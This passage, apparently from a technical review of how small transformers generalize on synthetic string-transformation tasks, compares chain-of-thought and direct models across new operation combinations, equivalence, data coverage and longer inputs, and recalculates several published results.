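| f2 then f3; f3 then f2; f2 then f2 | f3 then f3 | 100% | 9.19% |
| f2 then f3; f3 then f2; f3 then f3 | f2 then f2 | 6.66% | 10.25% |

The top two rows confirm that the answers for f1 and f2 were perfect because the two operations commute, giving the same result in either order. These rows are weak evidence about composition, though, because the labels again carry no information when the model trains on one order.

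The model scored 9.19 percent on f3 twice, which the paper describes as a collapse. It failed on most strings, but its score was more than twice what it would have got by always substituting the familiar operation, shifting the intermediate string instead of reversing it. That substitution gives the right answer only when shifting and reversing produce the same result. For four letters, this happens when two particular letters are equal, which is true of 26³ = 17,576 strings, or 3.8 percent.

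The last row is harder to explain because the traces fail too, which did not happen in the matching test with f1. Reversing a string twice, like applying ROT-13 twice, returns the original string. Training on such a pair therefore also fits the rule that any operation applied twice cancels out, which is true of f1 and f3 but false of f2. For f2 applied twice, this rule would give the right answer only on the 676 strings like ABAB that stay the same when shifted by two places, about 0.15 percent of the total. The scores of 0.01 percent with f1 and 10.25 percent with f3 are both far from that figure, so neither model seems to have adopted the rule consistently. But pairs that return the original string are still poor training examples, because a model could fit them by copying the prompt, so they provide little evidence about what the second label does.

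### New letter orders and new letters

Zhao and colleagues also made the task new by changing the strings while keeping the operations fixed. They first tested new arrangements of familiar letters (ABCD in training, BCDA in the test), then letters absent from the training strings. Exact match fell from 100 percent to 0 in both cases, for every combination of operations they tried.

Whether the training data determine the answer for a new arrangement depends on where each letter appeared. If B occurred in every position, the data fully determine its rotation in first place. If B occurred only in second place, the learner has to assume that a rotation changes a letter the same way in every position. People make that assumption naturally, but a transformer trained from scratch does not start with it.

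Whether a learner could handle new letters depends on the operation. A shift only changes the positions of letters, so a learner could apply it to any symbol by copying. Rotation replaces each letter with another, and the models see letters as symbols with no alphabetical order, so they can't work out what N becomes from knowing that A becomes N and B becomes O. Suppose the training examples rotate only the letters A to M, which become N to Z. Even a learner that assumes no two letters rotate to the same letter has 13! (about 6.2 billion) ways to match the remaining letters.

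Two failed chains show what went wrong. In one, a model trained on strings of the letters A to M received NNNQ with the labels [F2] [F1]. The correct chain shifts this to NNQN and then rotates that to AADA with ROT-13. The model instead wrote AACE and then NNPR. It got the shift wrong, although that step only required copying the unfamiliar letters in a new order. The letters it wrote there all come from A to M, the only letters that could appear at that step in training. It then applied ROT-13 correctly, since AACE rotates to NNPR.

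The other chain starts from NNNO and applies f1 twice. The correct intermediate string is AAAB, but the model wrote RVQS and then answered EIDF. The second step is again right, since ROT-13 turns RVQS into EIDF. The model could do this even though R, V, Q and S belong to the half of the alphabet that was supposed to be new, because rotating A to M produces N to Z. A model trained on f1 twice therefore saw those letters in every trace and learned to rotate them back. Assuming that [F1] means the same thing in both steps, the training data determined the answer to this item, but the model still failed to turn N into A in the first step.

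This chain also shows that, in the in-distribution scenario, at least this model had learned to rotate the intermediate string rather than copy the prompt for its answer. If it had learned to copy, it would have written NNNO here. But it had learned the rotation only in the position where that step appeared in training.

### Copied patterns or missing information?

Zhao and colleagues attribute the failures to copying. They argue that when the model is given a new sequence, it follows the most similar reasoning path from its training data, producing a chain that looks plausible but isn't inferred from the prompt.

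The edit distances reported for the four scenarios fit this account, and three of them can be calculated from it. A correct chain is 29 characters long, counting spaces, the remaining label and the marker that opens the answer. Two unrelated letters match by chance one time in 26, so a wrong four-letter string differs from the correct one in 3.85 places on average. If the new-composition model gets only its answer wrong, the distance should be 3.85/29 = 0.133. The partly unseen model should also get the digit in the remaining label wrong, because it always writes [F2], which gives 4.85/29 = 0.167. The unseen model should get both strings and the digit wrong, which gives 8.69/29 = 0.300.

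The calculation also changes how to interpret the distances. Zhao and colleagues present the rise from 0.13 to 0.30 as reasoning getting worse as the test moves away from the training data. If the models are copying, however, they are doing the same thing in all three scenarios, and the distance reflects only how much of the correct chain happens to match a familiar one.

Copying whole paths does not explain all the results. In the new-composition test, a model following the familiar path from f1 to f2 would have listed [F2] as the remaining operation, but the model correctly listed [F1]. The 9.19 percent with reversal is also too high for copying to explain. Nor is it clear why the models preferred copying to the simpler rule.

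The rival explanation is that the data lacked the information needed to rule out the wrong rule. In the terms of Pruthi and colleagues, the new-composition scenario has a missing pair, and the partly unseen scenario has an operation that never appears in second place. Both are failures of coverage. In their own experiments, they built sequences from six functions and withheld a random fifth of the sequences from training. Step-by-step models were still nearly perfect on the withheld sequences, even those with only two functions. Each withheld two-function sequence was also a missing pair, but each function had usually been followed by several others in training, so a rule like "after [F2], apply f1" would have produced errors on the training data. A missing pair seems to be harmful mainly when the remaining pairs are too few to show that the operations are independent.

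Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, offers another explanation: a model this small may learn to apply whole sequences without being able to split them into single operations. This fits the models trained on one sequence, since training never required them to split it. It fits the new-composition model less well, because that model got the first operation right every time. Small size alone is also unlikely to be the cause, because Zhao and colleagues report the same pattern in models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, and in larger existing models after fine-tuning.

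### What the quick recovery supports

The failures were easy to repair by fine-tuning the models on a small amount of data from the test distribution. A share of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, or about 69 examples in a full set of 456,976 strings, was enough for accuracy to rise quickly. The models recovered faster when their original training data were closer to the test data.

Zhao and colleagues call fine-tuning "a patch, not a panacea" because they think it slightly enlarges the set of patterns the model can reproduce without giving it any abstract ability to reason. The results with new letter orders give this view some support. Fine-tuning helped quickly when the examples differed from the test strings by few edits, but much less when they differed by three. Accuracy on the traces and on the answers also rose at different times, so a model could learn to produce the right answer before the right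 steps, or the reverse.

If the model failed because it lacked information, we would expect it to recover quickly. In the new-composition scenario, the model can already shift a string in either position and only has to learn that [F2] after [F2] still means a shift. An ideal learner could infer this from a single example. A model that recovers after seeing 69 strings cannot have memorized the answers for hundreds of thousands of others, so it must be applying an operation that works on strings in general. A "pattern" that covers every four-letter string is hard to distinguish from a rule, so the two explanations are more similar than they sound.

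In the unseen scenario, however, the recovery shows how fast the model learns a new operation, because the fine-tuning examples are the first to show what the new label stands for. The researchers compared model sizes in this scenario, training on f1 applied twice and fine-tuning on f2 applied twice. Models of other sizes closely matched the default model at each share of new data, although larger models reached near-perfect in-distribution accuracy more quickly.

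The recovery after fine-tuning on [F2] [F2] does not show whether the model learned to apply whatever operation is still listed or just added a special case to its old rule. With only f1 and f2, all four pairs have now appeared in training, so none is left to test. The researchers could tell these explanations apart by adding a third operation, withholding both [F2] [F2] and [F3] [F3], fine-tuning on the first, and testing on the second. The model would improve on both pairs if it had learned the general rule, but only on [F2] [F2] if it had learned a special case.

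## When do models succeed on new combinations of known operations?

Models that write out their steps can handle thousands of new combinations of known operations if each operation appears next to enough different operations in the training data. Models that give only the final answer mostly fail, and many of their apparent successes are on combinations that compute something they have already learned. Ramesh and colleagues compared the two kinds of model in 2023, two years before DataAlchemy.

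### From a hundred combinations to 3,125

The main experiments use the five-function chains from the displacement test. The functions are bijections, or one-to-one tables for replacing ten symbols. There are 21 functions, including the identity function, which changes nothing. They form 3,125 combinations when each function stays in its own position.

A direct model trains on the prompt and the final string, while a step-by-step model also trains on the string that each function produces. Each model was a 12-layer transformer trained from scratch on 100,000 examples at a time. One experiment combined a bijection with a permutation, which rearranges the six tokens without changing them.

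| Model | Functions combined | Combinations in training | Result on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step | Five bijections | The 21 functions, one at a time | Failure |
| Step-by-step | Five bijections | About 30 to 100 of 3,125 | Almost perfect |
| Direct | Five bijections | 2,000 of 3,125 | Failure |
| Direct | Two bijections | 500 of 625 | Failure |
| Direct | A bijection and a permutation | 250 of 625 | Success |

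Accuracy here is the share of the six output tokens that are correct, averaged over all combinations, including those in the training data. Including them has little effect on the score of a step-by-step model trained on 100 combinations, which are 3 percent of the total, but it matters a lot for a direct model trained on 2,000. If the direct model memorized its training combinations and picked symbols at random for the others, it would still score about 68 percent.

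Learning all 21 functions separately was not enough for the step-by-step models. They generalized to most combinations only when the training chains contained at least three functions other than the identity. But they did not need to see every pair of adjacent functions. With four bijections for each position, there are 16 possible pairs for any two adjacent positions, and the model that succeeded at displacement 0 after training on 10 longer combinations can have seen at most 10 of them.

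The attention pattern of a one-layer transformer suggests how it could combine functions so freely. Attention is the part of a transformer that brings in information from earlier tokens. At each step, the model's attention went mainly to two tokens, the label of the function to apply next and the symbol to apply it to. A model that works this way can apply each function regardless of which ones came before. By contrast, LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network, reached 100 percent accuracy on their training combinations but got at most 29 percent of the tokens right on new ones, where guessing would get 10 percent.

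If a task has T steps and each step is one of D operations, there are Dᵀ possible tasks. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a learner can generalize to all of them after training on a number of tasks roughly proportional to D, ignoring logarithmic factors. The theorem doesn't show that ordinary training will achieve this, but the paper's transformers did generalize this way on sparse parity problems, which ask whether a few selected bits contain an odd number of 1s. These models wrote out their steps and had worked examples in the prompt.

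### Why direct models struggle

A direct model has to apply all the functions in a single pass through its layers. Ramesh and colleagues argue that this limits the orders in which it can apply them. If the model computes F in an early layer and G in a later one, it can apply F and then G, but it can't apply G and then F unless it also learns a second copy of F in a layer after G. A step-by-step model makes a new pass for each function, so it can reuse the same layers.

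This argument does not explain the failure with two bijections, because their order was fixed, with the first always drawn from one set of 25 and the second from another. The model more likely failed because memorizing was easy. Two bijections in a row amount to one table with ten entries, so 500 training combinations contain only 5,000 entries, and a model of this size has about 2 million parameters. Ramesh and colleagues prove that a transformer with suitable parameters could compose the functions directly, but they note that training may arrive at parameters that only memorize.

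The order of operations does not matter when a bijection is combined with a permutation. A bijection changes which symbols appear and a permutation changes where they go, so the model can work out both at the same time. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that this is why the direct model succeeded, but they did not test this explanation.

Changing the training data can also help a direct model combine facts it learned separately. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) studies questions that require two facts in a row, such as finding a person's mother and then her employer. The model is similar to GPT-2, trained from scratch, and writes no intermediate steps. In the hard test, each fact appeared in training on its own but never in a two-fact question. With a change to the training distribution that the paper calls a position-aligned intervention, the model answered all of these questions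 correctly, but only after a long delay in training.

### Atom-Task: an operation practiced only by itself

In Ramesh and colleagues' training data, every function appeared in longer chains. Liang and colleagues tested a harder case with Atom-Task, in which one operation never appears in a longer chain during training. This is similar to the SCAN test in which "jump" appeared only by itself.

Five operations act on strings made of six Greek letters. Reverse flips the order of the symbols, and Rotate moves the first symbol to the end. Substitute swaps symbols in fixed pairs, such as α with β. Duplicate writes every symbol twice, and Deduplicate removes consecutive repeats. For example, Deduplicate turns βαα into βα, Rotate turns that into αβ, and Duplicate then gives ααββ.

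For each operation, the researchers made a training set of 4,000 one-step examples, 600 three-step chains and 400 five-step chains. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B separately on each set, with and without written steps, and averaged accuracy over three runs.

| Operation missing from training chains | Five steps, with CoT | Five steps, without CoT | Nine steps, with CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 97% | 30% | 87% |
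| Rotate | 92% | 36% | 80% |
| Deduplicate | 93% | 17% | 77% |
| Substitute | 91% | 21% | 71% |
| Duplicate | 85% | 17% | 67% |

At nine steps, the model trained on reversal only in isolation got 87 percent right with written steps and 6 percent without them. The five-step results are better evidence about new combinations, because the training data included chains of that length.

The scores may slightly overstate the success because some test chains may not contain the missing operation. The tests have the same form for every model, with 500 chains of each length. If each step is equally likely to be any of the five operations, about a third of five-step chains and 13 percent of nine-step chains leave out a given operation. But even if the reversal model solved every nine-step chain without a reversal, it must also have solved about 85 percent of the nine-step chains with one. For Duplicate,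 the weakest case, the same calculation gives 62 percent.

The format of the model's steps probably helps. Each step states the current string and the remaining operations, so a reversal in the middle of a chain looks much like the one-step reversals in training. The model still has to pick out the next operation from a longer list, but it can learn to do that from chains of the other four operations.

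### New combinations that compute old functions

A sequence of operations can be new to a model even though the model has already learned what the sequence does. Pruthi and colleagues call two sequences equivalent if they give the same output for the same input. Their operations include sort, which puts letters in alphabetical order; filter, which keeps only the vowels; and shift, which replaces each letter with the next one in the alphabet.

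| Sequence | String | After first operation | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort, then filter | TEACUP | ACEPTU | AEU |
| Filter, then sort | TEACUP | EAU | AEU |
| Shift, then filter | TEACUP | UFBDVQ | U |
| Filter, then shift | TEACUP | EAU | FBV |

Suppose a direct model has trained on sort-then-filter and is tested on filter-then-sort, which is not in its training data. Both orders give the vowels in alphabetical order for every string, so the model can succeed by ignoring the order of the labels. Ignoring the order fails if the model has trained on shift-then-filter and is tested on filter-then-shift. A step-by-step model is less likely to succeed this way even on filter-then-sort, because the intermediate strings differ: sorting first gives ACEPTU, while filtering first gives EAU.

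Pruthi and colleagues measure how much a test depends on such overlaps with

δ_equiv = (test sequences equivalent to at least one training sequence) / (all test sequences)

In the example, if the training data contain sort-then-filter and shift-then-filter and the test contains the two reversed orders, δ_equiv is ½. They argue that researchers should call a combination unseen only if it computes a new function, not if it merely arranges the labels in a new way.

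This also affects how to count combinations in earlier work. When Ramesh and colleagues let all five positions use the same four bijections and the identity, they had 3,125 prompts but only 1,365 different functions, because moving the identity to another position doesn't change the function. In DataAlchemy, applying ROT-13 and then the cyclic shift gives the same result as applying the shift first, which is how a model could get every answer right with every trace wrong.

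### How much equivalence explains

Pruthi and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on two sets of six functions. The uniform set contained random bijections, and no two combinations of them gave the same function. The diverse set contained sort, filter, shift, mode (return the most frequent letter), concatenate (join two strings) and union (list the distinct letters across two strings). Many combinations of these are equivalent. For instance, mode returns a single letter, so sorting before or after it makes no difference.

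No function occurs twice in a sequence, so there are 30 sequences of two functions and 720 of six. The step-by-step models were almost perfect on random 80/20 splits. On the same splits, the direct models scored exactly 0 for the uniform set at every length from two to six, even though they did well on new strings with the sequences they were trained on.

The direct models did much better, becoming nearly perfect, when the uniform set included the identity function. With six bijections and one identity, each composed function has seven equivalent sequences, one for each place where the identity can go. A random split puts five or six of the seven in the training data on average. In further tests, the direct models needed about four or five of the seven in training to get the others right. On the diverse set, they also did well without the identity, especially on sequences of four to six functions.

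To measure the effect of equivalence on the diverse set, the researchers linked two sequences if they produced the same output on at least 1 percent of 1,000 strings. Sequences connected by a chain of links formed one class. A direct model scored close to 0 when the training and test data had no classes in common, and about 80 percent when every test sequence shared a class with a training sequence. A fine-tuned version of Gemma 3 1B, an existing model, showed the same pattern.

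The increase was uneven. Accuracy was only 10 percent when half of the test sequences shared a class with the training data, and 45 percent when 70 percent did. So having an equivalent sequence in the training data was not always enough. Some equivalences hold for only some strings, and some classes are too small for the model to learn much from them.

The researchers also tried stricter definitions of equivalence:

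| Agreement needed to link two sequences | Accuracy with no shared classes | Accuracy with all classes shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 70% |
| 25% | 8% | 73% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
| 75% | 68% | 88% |
| 95% | 84% | 91% |

(The numbers vary slightly within the paper. The text gives 1 percent and 85 percent for the top and bottom of the middle column, and another table gives 0.4 percent and 78 percent for the top row.)

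Under a strict definition, two sequences that agree on 90 percent of strings can count as unrelated, so one can be in the training set and the other in the test set. This explains why the middle column rises. It also suggests that the direct model answers with the closest function it has learned. In the split made at 75 percent, no test sequence agrees with any training sequence on 75 percent or more of the strings, so a model that always used the closest learned function would score below 75 percent. The actual score was 68. The scores at 25, 50 and 95 percent are also below their limits. The 4 percent in the top row is above its limit of 1 percent, but the paper's other two figures for that case do not exceed it.

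Equivalence alone may not explain the near-zero score in the top row. At that setting, the 720 sequences of six functions form only 14 classes, which differ in how their sequences end. In one class, most sequences end with shift, and in another, they end with union followed by concatenate. Withholding a whole class may therefore also remove certain endings from the training data. The uniform set gives cleaner evidence because the direct models failed on it after a random split.

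Direct models can generalize to some combinations that compute new functions, although Pruthi and colleagues conclude that they do not. The direct model that Ramesh and colleagues trained on 250 combinations of a bijection and a permutation succeeded on the other 375, each of which was a different function. The model in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* also generalized, though it combines facts rather than operations. The conclusion does hold for the bijections in the studies by Pruthi and Ramesh and their colleagues. Pruthi and colleagues suggest that direct models scored above zero on bijections in the Ramesh study because the averages included training combinations and because the identity created equivalent sequences. Only the first reason applies to that study's main setup, because each bijection had its own position and moving the identity would have moved a bijection out of place.

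Equivalence can also cause errors in step-by-step models. On the diverse set, they sometimes gave a correct final answer after incorrect intermediate strings, so their final answers scored higher than their full chains. On the uniform set, the two scores were identical.

### Equivalent programs in LiveCodeBench

Pruthi and colleagues looked for the same effect in real code with LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that includes predicting a program's output. It contains several people's solutions to the same problem, which compute the same function in different ways. The researchers chose nine problems with six solutions each. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on mixtures of programs that included four solutions to each of zero, five or all nine problems, keeping the total number of training examples constant.

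Accuracy rose substantially as more of the problems appeared in training, but improved very little on problems whose solutions were all left out. Replacing the function names with random strings did not change the pattern, so the model was not just using the name to recall the answer. The model did reasonably well on the function distanceTraveled only if other solutions were in the training data. Accuracy on a few functions, such as minLength, improved without them, perhaps because the training data included similar programs under other names.

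This evidence is weaker than that from the experiments with strings. The solutions sometimes use different libraries and have very different structures, and the researchers could not control their length, the order of their operations or how well the training data covered them. They do not claim that equivalence is the only cause of the improvement. They also assume that Llama's original training did not include predicting the output of programs, citing the model's low accuracy before fine-tuning. But low accuracy does not show that the model had never seen these problems or their solutions.

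### Measuring coverage

Even when no two sequences are equivalent, the training data may show an operation in too few places. Pruthi and colleagues use two measures of this, both based on KL divergence. The first compares how often each operation appears in each position, and the second compares how often each ordered pair of neighbors appears:

D_pos = (1/k) Σⱼ KL(test operations in position j ‖ training operations in position j)

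D_pair = KL(test pairs ‖ training pairs)

Here k is the number of operations in a sequence. KL divergence is the sum of P_test × log(P_test / P_train) over all possibilities. It is 0 when the test and training frequencies are the same, and it grows when something common in the test is rare in training. If something in the test never occurs in training, the divergence is infinite.

To vary D_pos, the researchers favored half of the functions at each position in training and the other half in the test. At the strongest setting, a favored function had 220 times the weight of an unfavored one. As D_pos increased, accuracy fell steadily for both kinds of model, and it fell faster on the diverse set, where equivalences made shortcuts easier to learn. Changing the frequencies of pairs had less effect on the uniform set, where accuracy fell mainly when some pairs almost completely disappeared.

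Favoring certain functions also reduces the number of distinct sequences, from 360 to 50 at the strongest setting. The researchers trained other models on equally few sequences chosen without bias. These models did better, which confirms that coverage has its own effect. However, part of the original decline on the diverse set came from having fewer distinct sequences. Poor coverage may also explain why step-by-step models did well only on sequences close to the training length, because the functions' positions and neighbors change with length.

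In DataAlchemy's new-composition test, Zhao and colleagues trained on three of the four pairs of f1 and f2 and tested on the fourth, f1 followed by f1. If the three training pairs are equally common, f1 appears in each position a third of the time in training and always in the test, so D_pos is log 3, or about 1.1. In the partly unseen test, f1 never came second in training, so D_pos is infinite, correctly indicating that this test is worse.

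D_pair is infinite in both tests because the pair is missing from training. It is also infinite when Pruthi and colleagues withhold sequences of two functions at random, but this only slightly reduced the performance of their step-by-step models. D_pair does not measure how much evidence the remaining training data provides. In Pruthi and colleagues' training data, each function is still followed by four different functions on average, while f1 is followed by only one in DataAlchemy's.

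*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) also treats coverage as the limit on what a model can learn, but for different inputs to one fixed task. In its account, a model learns that two pieces of input are interchangeable from examples where they lead to the same results in the same contexts. Without enough of these examples, the model does not generalize reliably. For instance, training on "A is B" provides no such examples for "B is A". The account does not rule out other mechanisms when models succeed beyond their coverage.

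Later probes can be designed to avoid many of these problems. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) starts with 21 string functions, after removing any that duplicate another or leave most strings unchanged. It first trains models on all 441 ordered pairs, then uses chains of four or five functions. All orderings of the same functions go into the same split, so a model is never tested on a reordering of a chain it trained on. This removes the most obvious equivalent chains across splits, but chains made of different functions could still be equivalent.

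### Type diversity

Coverage describes where each operation appears, but the number of different operations may matter too. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) studies a similar question in language. It defines type diversity as the number of different rules, or constructors, for building a phrase of a given type. One constructor makes the noun phrase "a cat" from an article and a noun, and another makes "a cat on a mat" by adding a prepositional phrase. Adding a new kind of noun phrase therefore increases the type diversity of noun phrases, while adding more nouns does not.

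They tested this with COGS, a set of English sentences that a model has to translate into logical formulas. In the training sentences, noun phrases with a prepositional phrase appear only as objects, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate". The test uses them as subjects, as in "The pizza in the oven burned". They then added other kinds of phrases to the training data, but never the combination in the test.

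| Added to the training data, in order | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.7% |
| Phrases like "a dog eating a bone" as subjects | 6.2% |
| The same kind of phrase as objects | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses | 55.4% |
| Plurals | 69.3% |
| New verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two artificial kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% |

The additions made the training data larger, so the researchers also enlarged the original set by 60 percent with more sentences of the same kinds. This did not help. The new verb tenses are a second check because they add no new kinds of noun phrase. With them, the change in accuracy was small compared with the variation between runs.

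Moisio and colleagues then made 120 versions of SCAN with roughly equal amounts of data. The word "jump" again appeared only by itself in training, but they added as many as 90 invented verbs that also appeared in longer commands. Accuracy on longer commands with "jump" rose from almost zero to as much as 93 percent. Lake and Baroni had improved this score by adding longer commands with "jump" itself, but here the model had to learn from other verbs that verbs are interchangeable. Accuracy on new phrase structures rose similarly when the training data contained more structures of that type.

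Adding diversity can also lower accuracy when the amount of data is fixed, because each item gets fewer examples. With 90 extra verbs already in the data, adding 90 extra verb-phrase structures reduced accuracy on "jump" from 93 to 76 percent. On SLOG, a broader set of tests like COGS, adding diversity and changing the format of the formulas raised the average only from 27.7 to 47.7 percent. All of these models were small transformers that translated sentences without writing intermediate steps, so the results may not apply to chains of operations.

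### Why DataAlchemy's models failed

Coverage is the best-tested explanation for the contrast, since Pruthi and colleagues varied it deliberately. But nobody has repeated DataAlchemy's test of new compositions with better coverage and everything else unchanged, so the role of coverage in that result is still an inference.

The number of operations is a more speculative explanation. DataAlchemy's main tests use only two, while the other probes use between five and 21. The results with invented verbs suggest that models learn to treat operations as interchangeable more easily when they train on more of them. However, the probes also differ in coverage, models and training data. With only two operations, a test can't withhold a pair and still show its first operation with several different followers. To separate the two factors, researchers would have to vary the number of operations while keeping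 the number of followers constant, in models that write out their steps.

Coverage cannot fully explain the success on Atom-Task. The missing operation never appeared next to another operation in the training data, which is worse coverage than in DataAlchemy's new-composition test, but the model usually used it correctly in chains. The model's earlier training may explain this. When Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on one-step examples alone, it got 92 percent of three-step chains right when it wrote out the steps. The models that Ramesh and colleagues trained from scratch on single functions failed to combine them.

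*Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025) provides some direct evidence from experiments with controlled pretraining data and two operations, a shift and a traversal. A model pretrained only on the single operations solved none of the combined problems. When combined problems made up 2.5 percent of the pretraining data, exact match reached 75 percent, so a small amount of exposure can have a large effect. But the tested combination was then part of the pretraining data, so this result does not show that practice with some combinations helps with others.

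Earlier training alone is not enough, since Zhao and colleagues found similar failures after fine-tuning existing models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. The labels may be part of the reason, because Atom-Task's sample chains use abbreviations such as "Rev" and "Dup", which a model trained on a lot of code might recognize, while "[F1]" has no meaning outside DataAlchemy. Fine-tuning the same model on Atom-Task with meaningless labels would show how much the familiar names help.

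## Can models handle longer inputs or more steps than in training?

The evidence is mixed. DataAlchemy's models failed at every length except those in their training data, while the model fine-tuned on Atom-Task solved most chains three times as long as any it had trained on. Much of the difference seems to come from how many lengths the training data include and how the steps are written.

Length can increase in two ways that need separate tests. A longer input string makes every step bigger, and a longer chain adds steps. Both also make the whole text longer, which is itself a difficulty.

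### Strings of a new length

Zhao and colleagues trained models only on four-letter strings and tested them on strings of two to six letters. Exact match was 100 percent at four letters and 0 at every other length. In one failure, the input was IGLLQ with the labels [F1] [F2]. The correct chain moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet to get VTYYD, then moves the first letter to the end to get TYYDV. The model wrote TYY as its trace and TYYV as its answer.

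Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models add or remove letters to reach the length they saw in training. The edit distances they report suggest that the models did this almost every time. The last column of the table gives the smallest edit distance that a four-letter output could have from the correct answer, divided by the length of the longer string.

| Letters in the test string | Exact match | Edit distance of the answer | Smallest possible for a four-letter output |
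|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0.500 | 2/4 = 0.500 |
| 3 | 0% | 0.254 | 1/4 = 0.250 |
| 4 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0% | 0.200 | 1/5 = 0.200 |
| 6 | 0% | 0.334 | 2/6 = 0.333 |

If the model's answers always had four letters, nearly all of them contained the right letters in the right order, apart from the ones the model had to drop or add. Any four-letter answer is further from a correct answer of six letters than from one of five, so the larger distances at two and six letters don't show that the model was doing anything different. Zhao and colleagues interpret them as performance getting worse as the task moves further from the training data.

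The failed chain also suggests how the model was working. The table below numbers the tokens in a training item and in the test item.

| Position | 1–4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9–11 | 12 | 13 | 14–17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training item | String | [F1] | [F2] | Trace marker | First trace letter | Other trace letters | [F2] | Answer marker | Answer |
| Test item | I G L L | Q | [F1] | [F2] | Trace marker | T Y Y | [F2] | Answer marker | T Y Y V |

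The longer prompt made the trace start one place later, at position 9. From there on, the model put every kind of token in the same position as in training. The letters also match their training positions. In training, positions 9 to 11 hold the rotations of the second, third and fourth letters of the string, and here G, L and L rotate to T, Y and Y. The last position of the answer holds the rotation of the first letter, which here is I. The model wrote its rotation, V, in that position even though V does not appear in the trace.

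This chain is probably typical, because its edit distance of 0.182 equals the reported average for five-letter strings. The correct chain is 33 characters long, counting spaces, and the model's version is missing three letters and three spaces, so the distance is 6/33.

The model seems to have learned what to write at each position. Nothing in the training data favored a more general rule, because "rotate every letter until you reach a label" and "at position 9, write the rotation of the letter at position 2" are equally accurate on four-letter strings. A person would prefer the first rule because it is easier to state, but the second may be easier for a transformer to learn.

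### Positional encodings

A transformer needs a way to represent the order of its tokens, usually a positional encoding. In an absolute encoding, each position has its own vector, which standard GPT models learn during training. Excluding any start or end markers, a four-letter item in DataAlchemy has 17 tokens and a correct five-letter item has 20. The model would therefore have needed barely trained vectors for the last three positions.

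Relative encodings instead represent the distance between two tokens. The LLaMA design uses a relative encoding, but training on a single length causes a similar problem. With two labels, each trace letter comes exactly seven tokens after the letter it depends on for four-letter strings, and eight tokens after it for five-letter strings. Zhao and colleagues report similar length failures for both designs.

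They also compared three ways of preparing the training text. Padding every item to the maximum length with filler tokens did not help with new string lengths, but packing many items together and cutting the result into equal segments did. They explain that packing exposes the model to a range of lengths, but the packed strings still had four letters each, except for any that a cut had split. The more important change may be that packing makes strings start at many positions, so a rule tied to position 9 no longer works.

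Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) get the same benefit deliberately in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*. They start each training item at a random position, so the model learns the position vectors it will need only in longer tests.

The best positional encoding also depends on the task. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained small transformers on problems of size 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. They tried nine options for positional encoding, including none, with three model sizes and five runs of each. Among the tasks that models could extend to longer inputs, different ones needed different encodings. Some models could still tell whether most bits in a string were 1s at eight times the training length, but none could tell whether the number of 1s was odd or even.

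This study counted a success if just one run stayed above 90 percent after adjusting for guessing, so the results show what is possible rather than what usually happens. The models also wrote no intermediate steps. Still, the study shows that a length failure with one encoding is weak evidence about transformers in general. DataAlchemy's failures could also come from its encoding, with or without a chain of thought.

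### Chains with more or fewer steps

Zhao and colleagues varied the number of steps by mixing examples with one, two and three operations, keeping the total amount of data constant. A larger share of one-step examples improved accuracy on one-step problems and lowered it on two-step problems. The models failed on problems whose number of steps never appeared in the training data.

The design partly caused the trade-off, since adding one-step examples meant removing others. The complete failures are more informative. In one, a model trained to apply ROT-13 twice was asked to apply it once to AABD, which should give NNOQ. The model wrote an eight-letter trace, NOAZNNOQ, and then answered AABD, which is the correct answer for two rotations.

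If all training items have the same number of steps, they fit more than one rule, just as they do when all strings have the same length. For example, DataAlchemy's two-step items fit both "write one intermediate string, then answer" and "write intermediate strings until one operation is left". One-step items are a slightly unfair test after training only on two-step items, because the model has never seen an item without an intermediate string.

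Even pretrained models can fail on chains of a different length from those used in fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B on two-step chains. Both models then got every two-step chain right, but no one-step chains and at most 0.26 percent of three-step chains.

### Atom-Task from three steps to nine

Liang and colleagues got very different results with Qwen3-4B on Atom-Task. They kept each training set at about 5,000 steps in total, so sets with longer chains had fewer chains. The table gives the percentage of chains that the model got right.

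| Training chains | Trace | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | Yes | 91.8 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| One step | No | 10.9 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Three steps | Yes | 99.3 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 79.3 |
| Three steps | No | 75.9 | 30.2 | 11.0 | 5.1 |
| Three and five steps | Yes | 100.0 | 97.9 | 94.0 | 90.4 |
| Three and five steps | No | 51.0 | 26.6 | 12.2 | 5.7 |

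Writing out the steps made a large difference, and so did the length of the training chains. Training on three-step chains instead of one-step chains raised accuracy at nine steps from 22 to 79 percent, and including some five-step chains raised it to 90 percent. The five-step chains each used at most two different operations, so they mainly gave the model practice with longer chains.

Accuracy at seven steps fell from 89 percent to 59 percent with a tenth as many three-step chains in the training data. It fell from 89 percent to 83 percent when the prompt didn't include a worked example.

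Atom-Task does not fully separate the number of steps from the length of the string. Each Duplicate operation doubles the string, and if operations are equally likely, a nine-step chain contains almost two duplications on average, so some of the decline in the table may come from longer strings rather than from more steps.

The format of the steps probably explains part of the contrast with DataAlchemy. Every step in Atom-Task, including the last, takes the same form, and the chain ends when the list of remaining operations is empty. A three-step chain therefore gives the model examples of lists with three, two and one operations, and the same rule leads from each list to the next. In DataAlchemy, the last operation is a special case because its result comes after the answer marker.

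### Removing the record of remaining operations

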